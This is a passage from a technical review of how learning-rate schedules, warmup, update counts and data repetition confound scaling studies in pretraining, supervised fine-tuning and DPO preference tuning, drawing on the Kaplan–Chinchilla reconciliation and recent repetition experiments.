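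A very small experiment shows how the same difficulty can arise when the number of prompts stays constant. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) applies DPO to sonnet writing and scores the output with chrF, which measures character-level overlap with a reference text. With 65 pairs, one for each of 65 prompts, the best checkpoint came in epoch 4 and improved on the SFT model by 0.28 points. With 325 pairs from 65 prompts, no checkpoint improved on the SFT model.

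The paper's explanation, that the larger set repeats the same prompts with slightly different rejected continuations, is plausible. But at the same batch size, an epoch of 325 pairs also contains five times as many updates as an epoch of 65, so the policy trained on the larger set had received more updates by the end of its first epoch than the other had by its best checkpoint. The policy trained on the larger set may have been overtrained before it was first evaluated. An improvement of 0.28 points on so little data could well be noise.

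*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) comes closer to the right design, although it doesn't vary the size of the dataset. It measures how much the results depend on which models wrote the responses. Its DPO runs all last 1,000 updates at a batch size of 128, with a search over learning rate and $\beta$. Training Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on an existing preference mixture, built for the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, raised its average score on seven benchmarks by 3.2 points. Five datasets that each took all their responses from a single pair of models raised it by 0.2 to 1.3 points, with an average of 0.55.

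Every run had the same number of updates, so the better result came from the content of the data. A researcher who had tried only the single-pair datasets might have seen a flat curve and wrongly concluded that the model had little left to gain from preference tuning. The design could easily be adapted to test the effect of data quantity by keeping the 1,000 updates and the search over settings and changing only the number of distinct pairs.

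### Which factors varied in each comparison

The table lists comparisons instead of papers because some papers contain more than one. "Own schedule" means that each condition had a separate run, and it doesn't imply any particular schedule shape.

| Comparison | Distinct examples | Updates | Schedule phase | Range of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khera and colleagues: checkpoints in one epoch | Varied | Varied | Probably varied; schedule not given | Varied |
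| Rafailov and colleagues: checkpoints in one epoch | Varied | Varied | Warmup, then no stated decay | Varied |
| Rafailov and colleagues: different $\beta$ and losses at one checkpoint | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Hou and colleagues: checkpoints over 200,000 prompts | Prompts varied; preference data fixed | Varied | Constant learning rate | Varied |
| Hou and colleagues: 1 to 16 responses per prompt | Responses varied; preference data fixed | Fixed, with larger batches | Constant learning rate | Fixed |
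| Bernardelle and Demartini: 20% to 100% subsets | Varied | Apparently varied | Own schedule | Varied |
| Bernardelle and Demartini: combined against single sources | Varied | Apparently varied | Own schedule | Varied |
| Zhang and colleagues: 2,500 to 10,000 examples | Varied | Varied | Depends on the checkpoint chosen | Probably varied |
| *Olmo 3*: dataset-size sweep | Varied | Varied | Own schedule | Probably varied |
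| *When Data is the Algorithm*: curated mixture against larger datasets | Varied | Probably varied | Own schedule | Varied |
| *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*: 65 against 325 pairs | Varied | Probably varied | Depends on the checkpoint chosen | Fixed |
| *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*: different sources of responses | Content varied; quantity not the question | Fixed | Own schedule | Not the question |

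## How did pretraining researchers separate data, schedule and optimizer settings?

Pretraining researchers faced a similar problem a few years earlier, when two influential studies reached conflicting conclusions about how much text a language model needs. The later study suggested that they differed because the earlier one had measured its models partway through their learning-rate schedules. In 2024 two groups tested this plausible and widely repeated explanation and found that it accounted for little of the disagreement, if any. Preference-tuning researchers can use their methods and learn from the mistakes they uncovered.

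### Two rules for spending a compute budget

A developer with a fixed amount of computing power can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. The cost is roughly

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one). For each budget $C$ some model size $N^*$ gives the lowest loss, and both studies described it with a power law, $N^* \propto C^a$. If the exponent $a$ is 0.5, model size and data should grow at the same rate. A larger exponent puts more of any new computing power into model size.

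Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated that the best model size grows as compute raised to the power 0.73. By their rule, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and estimated the exponent in three ways, getting 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. With an exponent of 0.5, the same developer should increase model size and text by about 3.2 times each. After a thousandfold increase in compute, the model sizes under the two rules differ by a factor of five.

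Hoffmann and colleagues then used their rule to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests, which showed that their rule was better than the earlier advice but not why the earlier advice was wrong.

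### The conjecture about unfinished schedules

Kaplan and colleagues trained most of their models for 250,000 updates, with 3,000 updates of warmup and then a cosine decay to zero. Their batches held about 524,000 tokens, so a full run covered 131 billion tokens. They estimated how a model would do with less text from its loss partway through the run, as at checkpoint (a) in the four-run example.

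Hoffmann and colleagues argued that these readings are higher than the loss a properly finished short run would reach. Training on little text would therefore look less effective than it is, and small budgets would seem to need more text than they do. As the budget grows, the amount of text needed would then appear to increase more slowly than it really does, and the best model size more quickly.

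Hoffmann and colleagues trained models with cosine schedules planned for 1, 1.1, 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 5 times the actual length of the run. The final loss was clearly worse when the schedule overshot the run by more than 25%. Kaplan and colleagues had also tested schedules, on a model with three million parameters, and called the choice "mostly irrelevant" provided that the summed learning rate was large enough and the run had a warmup and a final decay. The two results don't conflict, because a loss measured partway through a run is taken before the final decay.

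But a higher loss doesn't necessarily mean a different exponent. To find the best size for one budget, a researcher compares models of different sizes, each trained on as much text as the budget allows. If unfinished decay raised all of their losses equally, the best size would be the same. It could even make the best size look half as large as it really is, and the exponent would still be right as long as this happened at every budget. In logarithms the power law is a straight line,

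$$\log N^*(C) = \log k + a \log C$$

and halving $N^*$ throughout changes only the constant $k$. A mistake changes $a$ only if it distorts the choice of size more at one end of the compute range than at the other. Hoffmann and colleagues had shown that a mismatched decay raises the loss, but not that it does this.

### Correcting the recipe in stages

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) first closely imitated the Kaplan recipe, then corrected it in stages. They analysed over 900 training runs, covering 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters, two text datasets and twelve compute budgets, each double the one before. They found the model size with the lowest loss at each budget, then fitted a power law to the results.

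| Experiment | Exponent on RefinedWeb (95% interval) | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Best tokens per parameter on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the Kaplan recipe | 0.835 (0.82–0.85) | 0.864 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Counting the last layer | 0.706 (0.69–0.72) | 0.699 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.602 (0.59–0.62) | 0.603 | 7 to 50 |
| Matched cosine decay | 0.571 (0.56–0.59) | 0.574 | 10 to 39 |
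| Tuned batch size, learning rate and AdamW $\beta_2$ | 0.497 (0.49–0.50) | 0.518 | 14 to 16 |

The reproduction gives 0.835 rather than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had adjusted their exponent from 0.88 to 0.73. They suspected that their fixed batch size was inefficiently large for some runs, so they estimated how much compute it would have taken to reach each loss with much smaller batches.

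The first correction needs no new training because it only changes how model size and compute are counted. Kaplan and colleagues left out the language model's last layer, which turns its internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This layer holds about 8% of the parameters that do substantial computation in the largest model here, and about 94% in the smallest. Leaving it out greatly understates the size and compute of small models, which steepens the fitted line.

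Before the matched-decay experiment, the runs used the 131-billion-token schedule. The best ones trained on no more than 10 billion tokens, by which point the learning rate had fallen by less than 1.5%, so it was practically constant. In the matched-decay experiment, each combination of model size and budget had its own run, with a cosine schedule that ended when the budget did.

For the last row, the researchers tuned settings on small models and extrapolated to larger ones. The original recipe used 256 sequences per batch and a learning rate of 0.003 for every model. The tuned recipe used 20 sequences and a rate of 0.013 for the smallest model, and 640 sequences and a rate of 0.0024 for the largest. They also found that small batches need a higher $\beta_2$, a setting unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO. The optimizer AdamW divides each weight's adjustment by a running average of recent gradient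 sizes, and $\beta_2$ determines how many updates that average covers. At 0.95 it covers roughly the last 20, and at 0.99 roughly the last 100. Gradients from small batches are noisier, so the average needs to cover more updates.

The tuned runs went back to a constant learning rate, so the last row adds tuning to the shorter warmup (exponent 0.602), not to the matched decay. Porian and colleagues recovered the Chinchilla exponent without any learning rate decay.

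### Why a fixed warmup distorted the small runs

The Kaplan recipe warms up the learning rate over 3,000 updates, or about 1.57 billion tokens, so warmup takes up a larger share of shorter runs. If the best ratio is 20 tokens per parameter, roughly what Chinchilla used, the best model at the smallest of the twelve budgets would have about 10 million parameters and train on about 200 million tokens, which is 390 updates with the Kaplan batch. The learning rate would reach only 13% of its peak by the end of that run. At the largest budget, the best run would last about 17,600 updates, and warmup would take up 17% of them.

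At small budgets, the comparison between model sizes was unfair. A model smaller than the ideal could take more updates on the same budget, get further through the warmup and reach a lower loss for that reason alone. The best size therefore looked too small at small budgets and about right at large ones, which made it appear to grow too fast with budget and distorted the scaling exponent.

Porian and colleagues replaced the fixed warmup with one that lasts for as many tokens as the model has parameters. A run of 20 tokens per parameter therefore spends a twentieth of its tokens on warmup, whatever the model's size. With this change, the best runs in their experiment always lasted at least five times as long as the warmup.

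### Why decay changed the loss but hardly the exponent

Matching the learning-rate decay to the length of the run moved the exponent from 0.602 to 0.571, about a tenth of the gap between the reproduction and the final result. But it lowered the loss substantially, and the benefit grew with the compute budget. Shorter warmup and tuned optimizer settings each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats per token at small budgets but made little difference at large ones. A reduction of 0.5 nats means the model gives the correct next token about 1.6 times the probability, on a geometric average.

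Learning-rate decay hardly changes the best model size at a given budget, probably because it helps models of different sizes by similar amounts. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) provides some theoretical support for this explanation. In its model of training, the learning-rate schedule changes the shape of the loss curve in nearly the same way regardless of model size, and the predictions closely match results from transformers trained on an image dataset.

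This is strong evidence against Hoffmann and colleagues' conjecture, if "schedule" means decay. Porian and colleagues discuss this in an appendix. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote of the learning-rate schedule in general, which could include warmup, and warmup turned out to matter. But the experiment they cited varied only the decay, and later papers took them to mean decay. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still gives the older explanation, attributing the Kaplan result to extrapolation from early, unfinished training.

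Learning rate decay had little effect on the exponent, but this does not show that it would have little effect on a plateau in preference tuning. A constant learning rate was good enough for finding the best model size because that depends only on which model has the lowest loss. A claim of saturation depends on how quality changes as data increase. If decay helps more in longer runs, as it did here, omitting it flattens the curve and can make later data look less useful than they are.

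### What a sequence of corrections can attribute

Each number in the table is the effect of one correction given those already made: 0.129 for counting the last layer, 0.104 for warmup and 0.105 for tuning. They add up to the whole gap of 0.338, but a different order might have produced different shares. For example, if a model trains badly because its batch is too large, fixing the warmup might help less before correcting the batch size than after.

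Porian and colleagues ran one more experiment that allows a partial check. To reproduce the adjusted exponent of 0.73, they kept the tuned settings but restored the original way of counting and the long warmup. On RefinedWeb this makes a two-by-two comparison:

| | Original optimizer settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| Original counting and warmup | 0.835 | 0.717 |
| Corrected counting and warmup | 0.602 | 0.497 |

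Tuning lowers the exponent by 0.118 or 0.105, depending on whether the counting and warmup are also corrected. Correcting the counting and warmup lowers it by 0.233 or 0.220, depending on whether the settings are also tuned. The order of these two sets of corrections evidently matters very little here, but the comparison doesn't show whether that holds for counting and warmup separately. None of these experiments combines the tuned settings with a matched decay, so the small effect of decay has been shown only for untuned runs.

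Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a different division of the blame at about the same time. They explained nearly all of the difference between 0.73 and 0.50 by the way Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters, combined with the small size of their models. A short calculation shows how counting can do so much. Suppose the Chinchilla rule is true, so that the best amount of text is proportional to the full model size $N_T$. Suppose also that the counted size $N_{\text{count}}$ grows as $N_T^s$. Counted compute is proportional to counted size times tokens, so it grows as $N_T^{s+1}$, and

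$$N_{\text{count}} \propto C_{\text{count}}^{\,s/(s+1)}$$

If a researcher counts all the parameters, $s=1$ and the exponent is 0.5. In a very small model, nearly all the parameters are in the embedding layers, which link tokens to the model's internal state. The number of embedding parameters grows in proportion to the model's width, while the number of other parameters grows as the cube of the width if depth and width increase together. A researcher who counts only the other parameters therefore has $s=3$ and finds an exponent of 0.75 instead of the true 0.5.

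Real models lie between these extremes, so Pearce and Song simulated training curves for 20 models, from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion. They got an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published version of the Chinchilla formula they used. They then trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

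They also varied the optimization while counting all parameters:

| Learning rate | Decay | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Same for every model | None | 0.58 |
| Best for each model | None | 0.49 |
| Best for each model | One cosine schedule per model | 0.46 |
| Best for each model | Six cosine schedules of different lengths per model | 0.49 |

Matching the decay to several training lengths raised the exponent slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas the conjecture predicts a decrease. Choosing the learning rate for each model had three times the effect. The 0.03 difference may be noise with models this small, but it certainly doesn't support the conjecture.

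The two groups agree that counting mattered and decay mostly didn't. They disagree about how much is left for warmup to explain, which Pearce and Song didn't examine, partly because they started from different exponents, 0.73 and 0.88, and partly because their models covered different ranges of size. From the smallest to the largest model that Porian and colleagues trained, the full size grows 174-fold and the counted size about 2,500-fold, which makes $s$ about 1.5. By the formula above, counting alone would then raise an exponent of 0.5 only to about 0.6. How much of a disagreement one factor explains therefore depends on which models the researcher trains, and a factor that dominates among tiny models may be negligible among large ones.

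No sequence of corrections can separate factors that always change together. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) shows how much this can hurt predictions. It fits loss formulas to runs in which data and model size always rise in proportion, then tests them on runs with other proportions. On average, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula explained 78% of the variation in those runs, and Kaplan and colleagues' formula explained 50%. A preference-tuning study that trains for one epoch on each dataset size has the same weakness, because the number of preference pairs and the number of updates rise together.

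### An error in the curve fit

Even well-designed runs can give the wrong answer if the fit is poor. The third of the Chinchilla methods fitted a formula to the final losses of all the runs:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $E$ is the loss that no amount of size or data can remove, and the other terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, couldn't obtain the original data, so they reconstructed 240 runs from the positions and colours of the points in a published plot. Refitting the formula changed the exponent only from 0.454 to 0.513, but at Chinchilla's scale this lowers the recommended ratio from about 70 tokens per parameter to about 20. The new ratio agrees with the other two methods and with how the team trained Chinchilla.

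There were two causes. The original team averaged the errors over runs when they should have summed them, and at that scale the fitting program stopped before it found the best values. The early stop also produced a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455, so narrow that it would have required about 600,000 training runs. The second cause was that the paper rounded $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset.

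A good fit can also mislead if the formula is wrong. On one collection of runs, an alternative formula in *Skaling* (2026) more than halved the Chinchilla formula's error when extrapolating to more data. Preference-tuning studies have far fewer points to catch such mistakes; Khera and colleagues had six scores per dataset. An implausible interval revealed the mistake in the Chinchilla analysis, which had hundreds of runs. A similar mistake would be hard to notice with six points and no interval.

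### One long run with several endings

Porian and colleagues used about twice the computing power for their matched decay, because each length needed its own run. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* describes a design that needs less. The researcher trains one long run at a constant learning rate and saves checkpoints along the way. From several of these checkpoints, they start a separate branch that goes straight into a cooldown. Each branch produces a finished model for a different amount of data, while the main run continues at the full rate.

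This works only if a short cooldown is as good as a long decay. A linear cooldown over the last 20% of the run matched a well-tuned cosine schedule almost exactly at several training lengths. For a model with one billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the two schedules had average benchmark scores of 46.20 and 46.26. The best constant learning rate was about half the best peak rate for cosine. Extending the cooldown beyond 20% helped little. In a run of 200,000 updates, a differently shaped cooldown nearly matched cosine with 10,000 updates.

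The saving is easy to work out. Suppose the finished models are to have lengths $T_1 < T_2 < \dots < T_k$ and the cooldown takes a fraction $f$ of each. Then

$$\text{separate runs} = \sum_i T_i, \qquad \text{branches} = (1-f)\,T_k + f\sum_i T_i$$

The main run only has to reach the start of the last cooldown, and each branch adds its own cooldown. Separate runs of 10, 15, 20 and 25 tokens per parameter take 70 tokens per parameter in total. With 10% cooldowns, branching takes 22.5 for the main run plus 7 for the cooldowns, or 29.5, which is 42% as much. The paper estimates that training the Chinchilla models this way would have taken $2.36 \times 10^{23}$ operations instead of $5.59 \times 10^{23}$, also 42%.

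Model developers now use this design. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a sweep over four model sizes and six learning rates, with cooldowns at five points between 60 and 960 billion tokens. The sweep takes 24 long runs and produces up to 120 finished models. In the basic design, every branch inherits the same peak learning rate, even though short and long runs may need different ones. Sweeping the learning rate removes this limitation.

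All branches of a run have also trained on the same early text in the same order, so an unlucky stretch of data affects every branch that starts after it. This makes differences between training lengths less noisy, but the branches are not independent experiments, so measuring how much the results vary requires several main runs. More importantly, branching separates the schedule from the amount of data and the number of updates, but those two still increase together.

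### Formulas that include the schedule

A formula that predicted what a checkpoint would have scored after a cooldown would make even the branches unnecessary. The formula from Tissue and colleagues, which has terms for the summed learning rate and for the fall in the rate, was an early attempt. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (2025) extends the idea to entire loss curves, including those for schedules with sudden jumps. According to the paper, the usual approach of fitting final losses under one schedule takes more than ten full training runs.

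Others derive such formulas from simplified models of training. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) does so for a problem simple enough to analyse mathematically, and its formula closely matches simulated training under cosine, constant-then-decay and cyclic schedules. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (2026) analyses how much of a run should go to learning-rate decay. In one regime, the best share shrinks as a power of the run's length, which is consistent with the finding that long pretraining runs can use a proportionally shorter cooldown. The theorem applies only to sufficiently long runs, so it can't be used to choose the share for a run of 50 updates.

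Warmup received less attention until Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, varied warmup length, peak learning rate and run length together. At low peak rates, little or no warmup was best, and the best length hardly changed as training continued. At high peak rates, the best length increased with run length, sometimes almost in proportion. Their best runs of 128,000 updates spent 23% to 39% of the run in warmup.

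They explain this with a model in which each update multiplies the error along one direction by $(1-\eta h)^2$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $h$ is how sharply the loss curves in that direction. In a direction with $\eta h = 0.1$ at the peak rate, each update leaves 81% of the error. In a much more sharply curved direction with $\eta h = 1.9$, each update overshoots the minimum and also leaves 81%. Halving the learning rate slows progress in the first direction, where each update now leaves 90% of the error, but speeds it up in the second, where each update leaves only 0.25%. Warmup passes through these lower rates on the way up, so it removes errors that would linger at the peak. A higher peak rate causes overshooting in more directions, so a longer warmup helps.

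The small runs in Porian and colleagues' study needed a shorter warmup, but a shorter warmup is not better in general. Topollai and Choromanska found that limiting warmup to 1,000 updates can make a high learning rate look bad even if it would have been competitive had the warmup been longer. A study that fixes the warmup and then searches for the best learning rate at each training length may therefore measure the effect of its warmup rule.

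### What carries over to preference tuning

The long warmup distorted small pretraining runs whose ideal length was a few hundred updates. Preference-tuning runs are often that short, and training on subsets of the data makes them shorter, so the same mistake is easy to make. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives two customary rules for warmup, 3–10% of the run for fine-tuning and 50 to 200 updates for supervised fine-tuning. A run of fewer than 500 updates cannot satisfy both, because 10% of it is fewer than 50 updates.

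Published DPO recipes set warmup either as a percentage of the run or as a fixed number of updates. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) uses 3% of each run. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* uses 10%, even for two stages of only 58 and 69 updates. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) uses 20 updates, and the original DPO recipe uses 150. The table shows the summed learning rate that three such rules would give to runs of 50, 125 and 500 updates, as in a study that trains on 10%, 25% and 100% of a dataset. It assumes a constant rate of $p$ after warmup, to isolate the effect of warmup itself.

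| Warmup | 50 updates | 125 updates | 500 updates | Longest run relative to shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the run | 47.5p | 119p | 475p | 10 times |
| 20 updates | 40p | 115p | 490p | 12 times |
| 150 updates | 8p | 52p | 425p | 51 times |

With a fixed warmup of 150 updates, a run with ten times the data gets 51 times the summed learning rate. If quality rises steeply with dataset size in such a study, the small subsets may have had too few preference pairs, or the short runs may have barely changed the policy. The fixed warmup would make extra data look more valuable, so it would make early saturation harder to detect. If the policy is prone to over-optimization, the warmup could instead make extra data look less valuable, because short runs would end before the policy got worse and long runs would end after.

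That uncertainty about direction is a major difference from pretraining. Further pretraining on fresh text normally lowers the loss, so a badly scheduled run looks worse than it should. Preference tuning is usually judged by win rate, which can fall while the training objective improves. Even in pretraining, a lower loss doesn't always come with better benchmark scores. In the one-billion-parameter experiment above, decaying the cosine schedule to zero gave a slightly lower average benchmark score than stopping at a tenth of the peak learning rate (45.88 against 46.26), although decaying further generally improved the loss. A cooldown might help a preference-tuned policy by reducing noise in its weights, or harm it by letting it fit the preference pairs too closely.

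The numerical results don't transfer to preference tuning either. The exponents describe a trade-off between model size and amount of text, which doesn't arise when a developer tunes an existing model. Preference tuning also starts from trained weights and uses learning rates around a thousand times lower than those in the pretraining experiments. By Topollai and Choromanska's reasoning, a low rate might make warmup nearly unnecessary. But what counts as low depends on how sharply the loss curves, which they measured only in pretraining.

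There is little direct evidence from DPO on the effect of the learning-rate schedule. Mahadik and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule for every run in their main search over DPO settings. *LSC-DPO* (2026) compares linear, cosine and exponential schedules for $\beta$, not for the learning rate.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. It trains a one-billion-parameter Llama model with two variants of DPO, at three learning rates and for either 52 or 104 updates. The learning rate warms up for 20 updates, which is 38% of the shorter run and 19% of the longer, and then stays constant. Because the rate never decays, the experiment varies the length of training but not the shape of the decay.

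Two runs in the grid have similar summed learning rates but different numbers of updates. One has 52 updates at a learning rate of 0.000005, which sums to about 0.00021, and the other has 104 updates at 0.000002, which sums to about 0.00019. Comparing them would come close to separating the number of updates from the total distance travelled. However, the evaluation uses 224 prompts, and a typical win rate on them has an interval of about 6.5 percentage points either way, so an effect of schedule or length would have to be large to show up.

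None of these DPO studies holds the pairs and the number of updates constant while changing the learning-rate schedule. Cooldown branches would be a way to start without much compute. To get models finished after 50, 125, 250 and 500 updates, separate runs take 925 updates in all, while branches with 20% cooldowns from one shared run take 585. This saving is modest, but the branches would also show how much of a published plateau comes from evaluating checkpoints before their cooldown. The shortest cooldown would last only 10 updates, which may be too few, because the pretraining evidence suggests that a cooldown must be long enough in absolute terms as well as in proportion to the run.

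Even with branches, the number of pairs and the number of updates would still rise together. To separate them, a researcher has to show a model the same examples more than once, as pretraining researchers have done with text.

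## Do more distinct examples help when the number of updates is fixed?

A researcher can separate the effect of distinct examples from the effect of updates by fixing the number of updates and changing how often each example repeats. At a constant batch size, halving the dataset and doubling the epochs leaves the number of updates unchanged. In the four-run example, the repeated run (c) makes ten passes over 6,400 preference pairs, and the full run (d) makes one pass over 64,000, so both make the same number of updates. If each run also completes its own learning-rate schedule, the remaining difference is in the number or variety of the examples.

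Researchers have varied the number of distinct examples while holding the number of updates fixed in pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Repeating examples a few times did almost no harm in pretraining, helped a great deal in supervised fine-tuning on reasoning, and made no visible difference in reinforcement learning. Nobody appears to have published the same experiment with preference pairs, so any answer for preference tuning has to be inferred from these results.

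### Repeated text in pretraining

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) describes training more than 400 models, ranging from 10 million to 9 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, runs with the same compute budget had the same model size and total number of tokens, and only the number of distinct tokens varied. Each smaller dataset was a subset of the larger ones, and each run had its own cosine schedule.

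Fresh text always gave the lowest loss, but repeating text a few times raised the loss only slightly. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that made four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a loss 0.5% higher than the same model after one pass over 178 billion. Repetition made no difference to performance on downstream tasks for up to four passes.

The comparison with fresh text makes this result informative. Galactica, an earlier family of language models, kept improving over 4.25 epochs. But as Muennighoff and colleagues point out, its developers had no matching run on unique data, so we can't tell from their result how much the repetition hurt performance.

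To describe how repeats lose value, the researchers replaced the number of tokens in the Chinchilla formula with a smaller number of effective tokens:

$$D' = U + U R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)$$

Here $U$ is the number of distinct tokens, $R$ is the number of repeats after the first pass, and $R^*$ is a constant, which they estimated at about 15. When $R$ is small, $D'$ is close to the total number of tokens presented. As $R$ grows, $D'$ approaches a ceiling of 16 times the distinct tokens. Putting some values into the formula gives:

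| Epochs | Fresh tokens worth as much as 100 presented tokens |
|---|---|
| 2 | 98 |
| 4 | 93 |
| 10 | 78 |
| 16 | 66 |
| 64 | 25 |

Returns fall off quickly after about 16 epochs. If preference pairs behaved the same way, ten passes over 6,400 pairs would be as useful as one pass over about 50,000, and most of the 57,600 extra pairs in the full run would add very little. But we have no particular reason to expect the same constant to apply to preference pairs.

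The formula also allows repeated tokens to become worthless but not harmful, yet some heavily repeated runs, such as those with 44 epochs, got worse partway through. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) reports that, for a model with 59 million parameters, a second epoch kept most of the value of fresh text. But when the whole token budget came from 32 passes over a small dataset, the loss rose to between 1.6 and 3.7 times its value with fresh text, a far larger increase than a formula of this kind can produce. At a fixed token budget, repeating the whole dataset gave a higher loss than fresh text at every model size.

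### Fewer examples and more epochs on reasoning traces

Supervised fine-tuning produced a very different result. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) taught pretrained models to reason from long chains of thought (worked solutions) written by stronger models. They drew nine nested training sets, ranging from 200 to 51,200 examples, from the data for Olmo 3's supervised stage. They trained for 1 to 256 epochs, with at most 51,200 updates. The batch size was one, so the number of updates equaled the number of example presentations.

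Every combination was a separate run from the pretrained model, with warmup over the first 10% and then a cosine decay. None of the scores therefore comes from a checkpoint with an unfinished schedule. The tests were the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, with 30 mathematics problems each, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. These are the average accuracies in per cent for runs of 51,200 updates:

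| Epochs | Distinct examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 25,600 | 22.6 | 18.9 | 16.2 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 64 | 800 | 38.9 | 34.4 | 18.7 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

Olmo3-7B and Qwen3-8B scored more than twice as high after 16 passes over 3,200 examples as after one pass over 51,200. Olmo3-7B did better on all three tests, scoring 42.3% rather than 17.7% on AIME 2024, 39.2% rather than 22.3% on AIME 2025, and 34.0% rather than 11.5% on GPQA.

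In the lower half of the table, more distinct examples help, so fewer examples are not always better. Qwen3-8B scored 7 points higher with 3,200 examples than with 400, and Qwen3-4B scored 17 points higher with 6,400 than with 400. At this budget, each of these two models did best with a dataset size somewhere in the middle, while Olmo3-7B did about equally well with 400 to 3,200 examples.

Kopiczko and colleagues propose a signal for when to stop adding epochs. They measured how often the model's top prediction for the next token matched the actual one on 200 of the training examples. This token accuracy depended mainly on the number of epochs, and hardly on the size of the dataset. For Olmo3-7B it rose from 76% after one epoch to 92% after eight and 98% after sixteen, and benchmark scores stopped improving at about the point where it reached 100%. A developer can compute token accuracy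 without a separate test set, but it works better as a warning that more epochs will soon stop helping than as a target. Qwen3-4B did best at 96% token accuracy, and training it for twice as many epochs on half the data raised token accuracy to 99.9% but lowered its benchmark score by 3.4 points.

### How much of the gain comes from finishing the answer?

One of the scores above is suspiciously low. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, yet Olmo3-7B scored 11.5% after one epoch. The model was often still reasoning when it reached the limit of 30,000 tokens, and an unfinished response counts as wrong. An appendix to the paper breaks down 792 GPQA responses for each of three training runs (its overall scores are somewhat higher than those in the main results):

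| Epochs | Distinct examples | Responses finished | Correct | Correct as a share of finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 244 | 105 | 43.0% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 488 | 223 | 45.7% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 781 | 317 | 40.6% |

The number of correct answers and the number of finished responses both tripled. If the single-epoch model had finished 781 responses and got 43% of them right, it would have had 336 correct answers, more than the model trained for 16 epochs. This calculation slightly understates the benefit of repetition, because the questions a model finishes are probably the easier ones. Even so, most of the gain on this test seems to come from learning to reach an answer, with little sign of better reasoning.

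Another experiment fits this interpretation. It compared training Olmo3-7B on solutions that ended in the wrong answer with training it on correct ones. After 16 passes over 400 examples, the model trained on wrong solutions scored 29.3% on GPQA and 40.0% on AIME 2024, while the model trained on correct ones scored 23.4% and 37.3%. The wrong solutions may come from harder problems, as the paper suggests. But if correctness matters this little, the model is probably learning the form of a long solution, including how to end it.

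This limits how far the result applies to preference tuning, where the policy can normally already finish an answer. The steep early rise in Khera and colleagues' KTO experiments raised the same issue.

Each configuration ran with only one random seed, and AIME has few problems, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little. The researchers chose the learning rate on the single-epoch run and kept it for all the others, which should have favoured the single-epoch run and so makes the result more convincing. The effect of the batch size of one is harder to judge, because with a batch of 128 the same 51,200 presentations would make only 400 updates, and the best number of epochs could be quite different.

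It is still unclear why repetition helps, and Kopiczko and colleagues present it as an open problem. *Less Data, Faster Training* (2026) attributes faster learning on repeated smaller datasets to sampling biases.

### When a better fine-tuning score leads to a worse model

A small amount of repetition also helps at a more typical batch size. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on mathematical reasoning with a batch size of 128, then trained them further with reinforcement learning. In most of their experiments, two epochs on half the examples beat one epoch on all of them, both right after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning.

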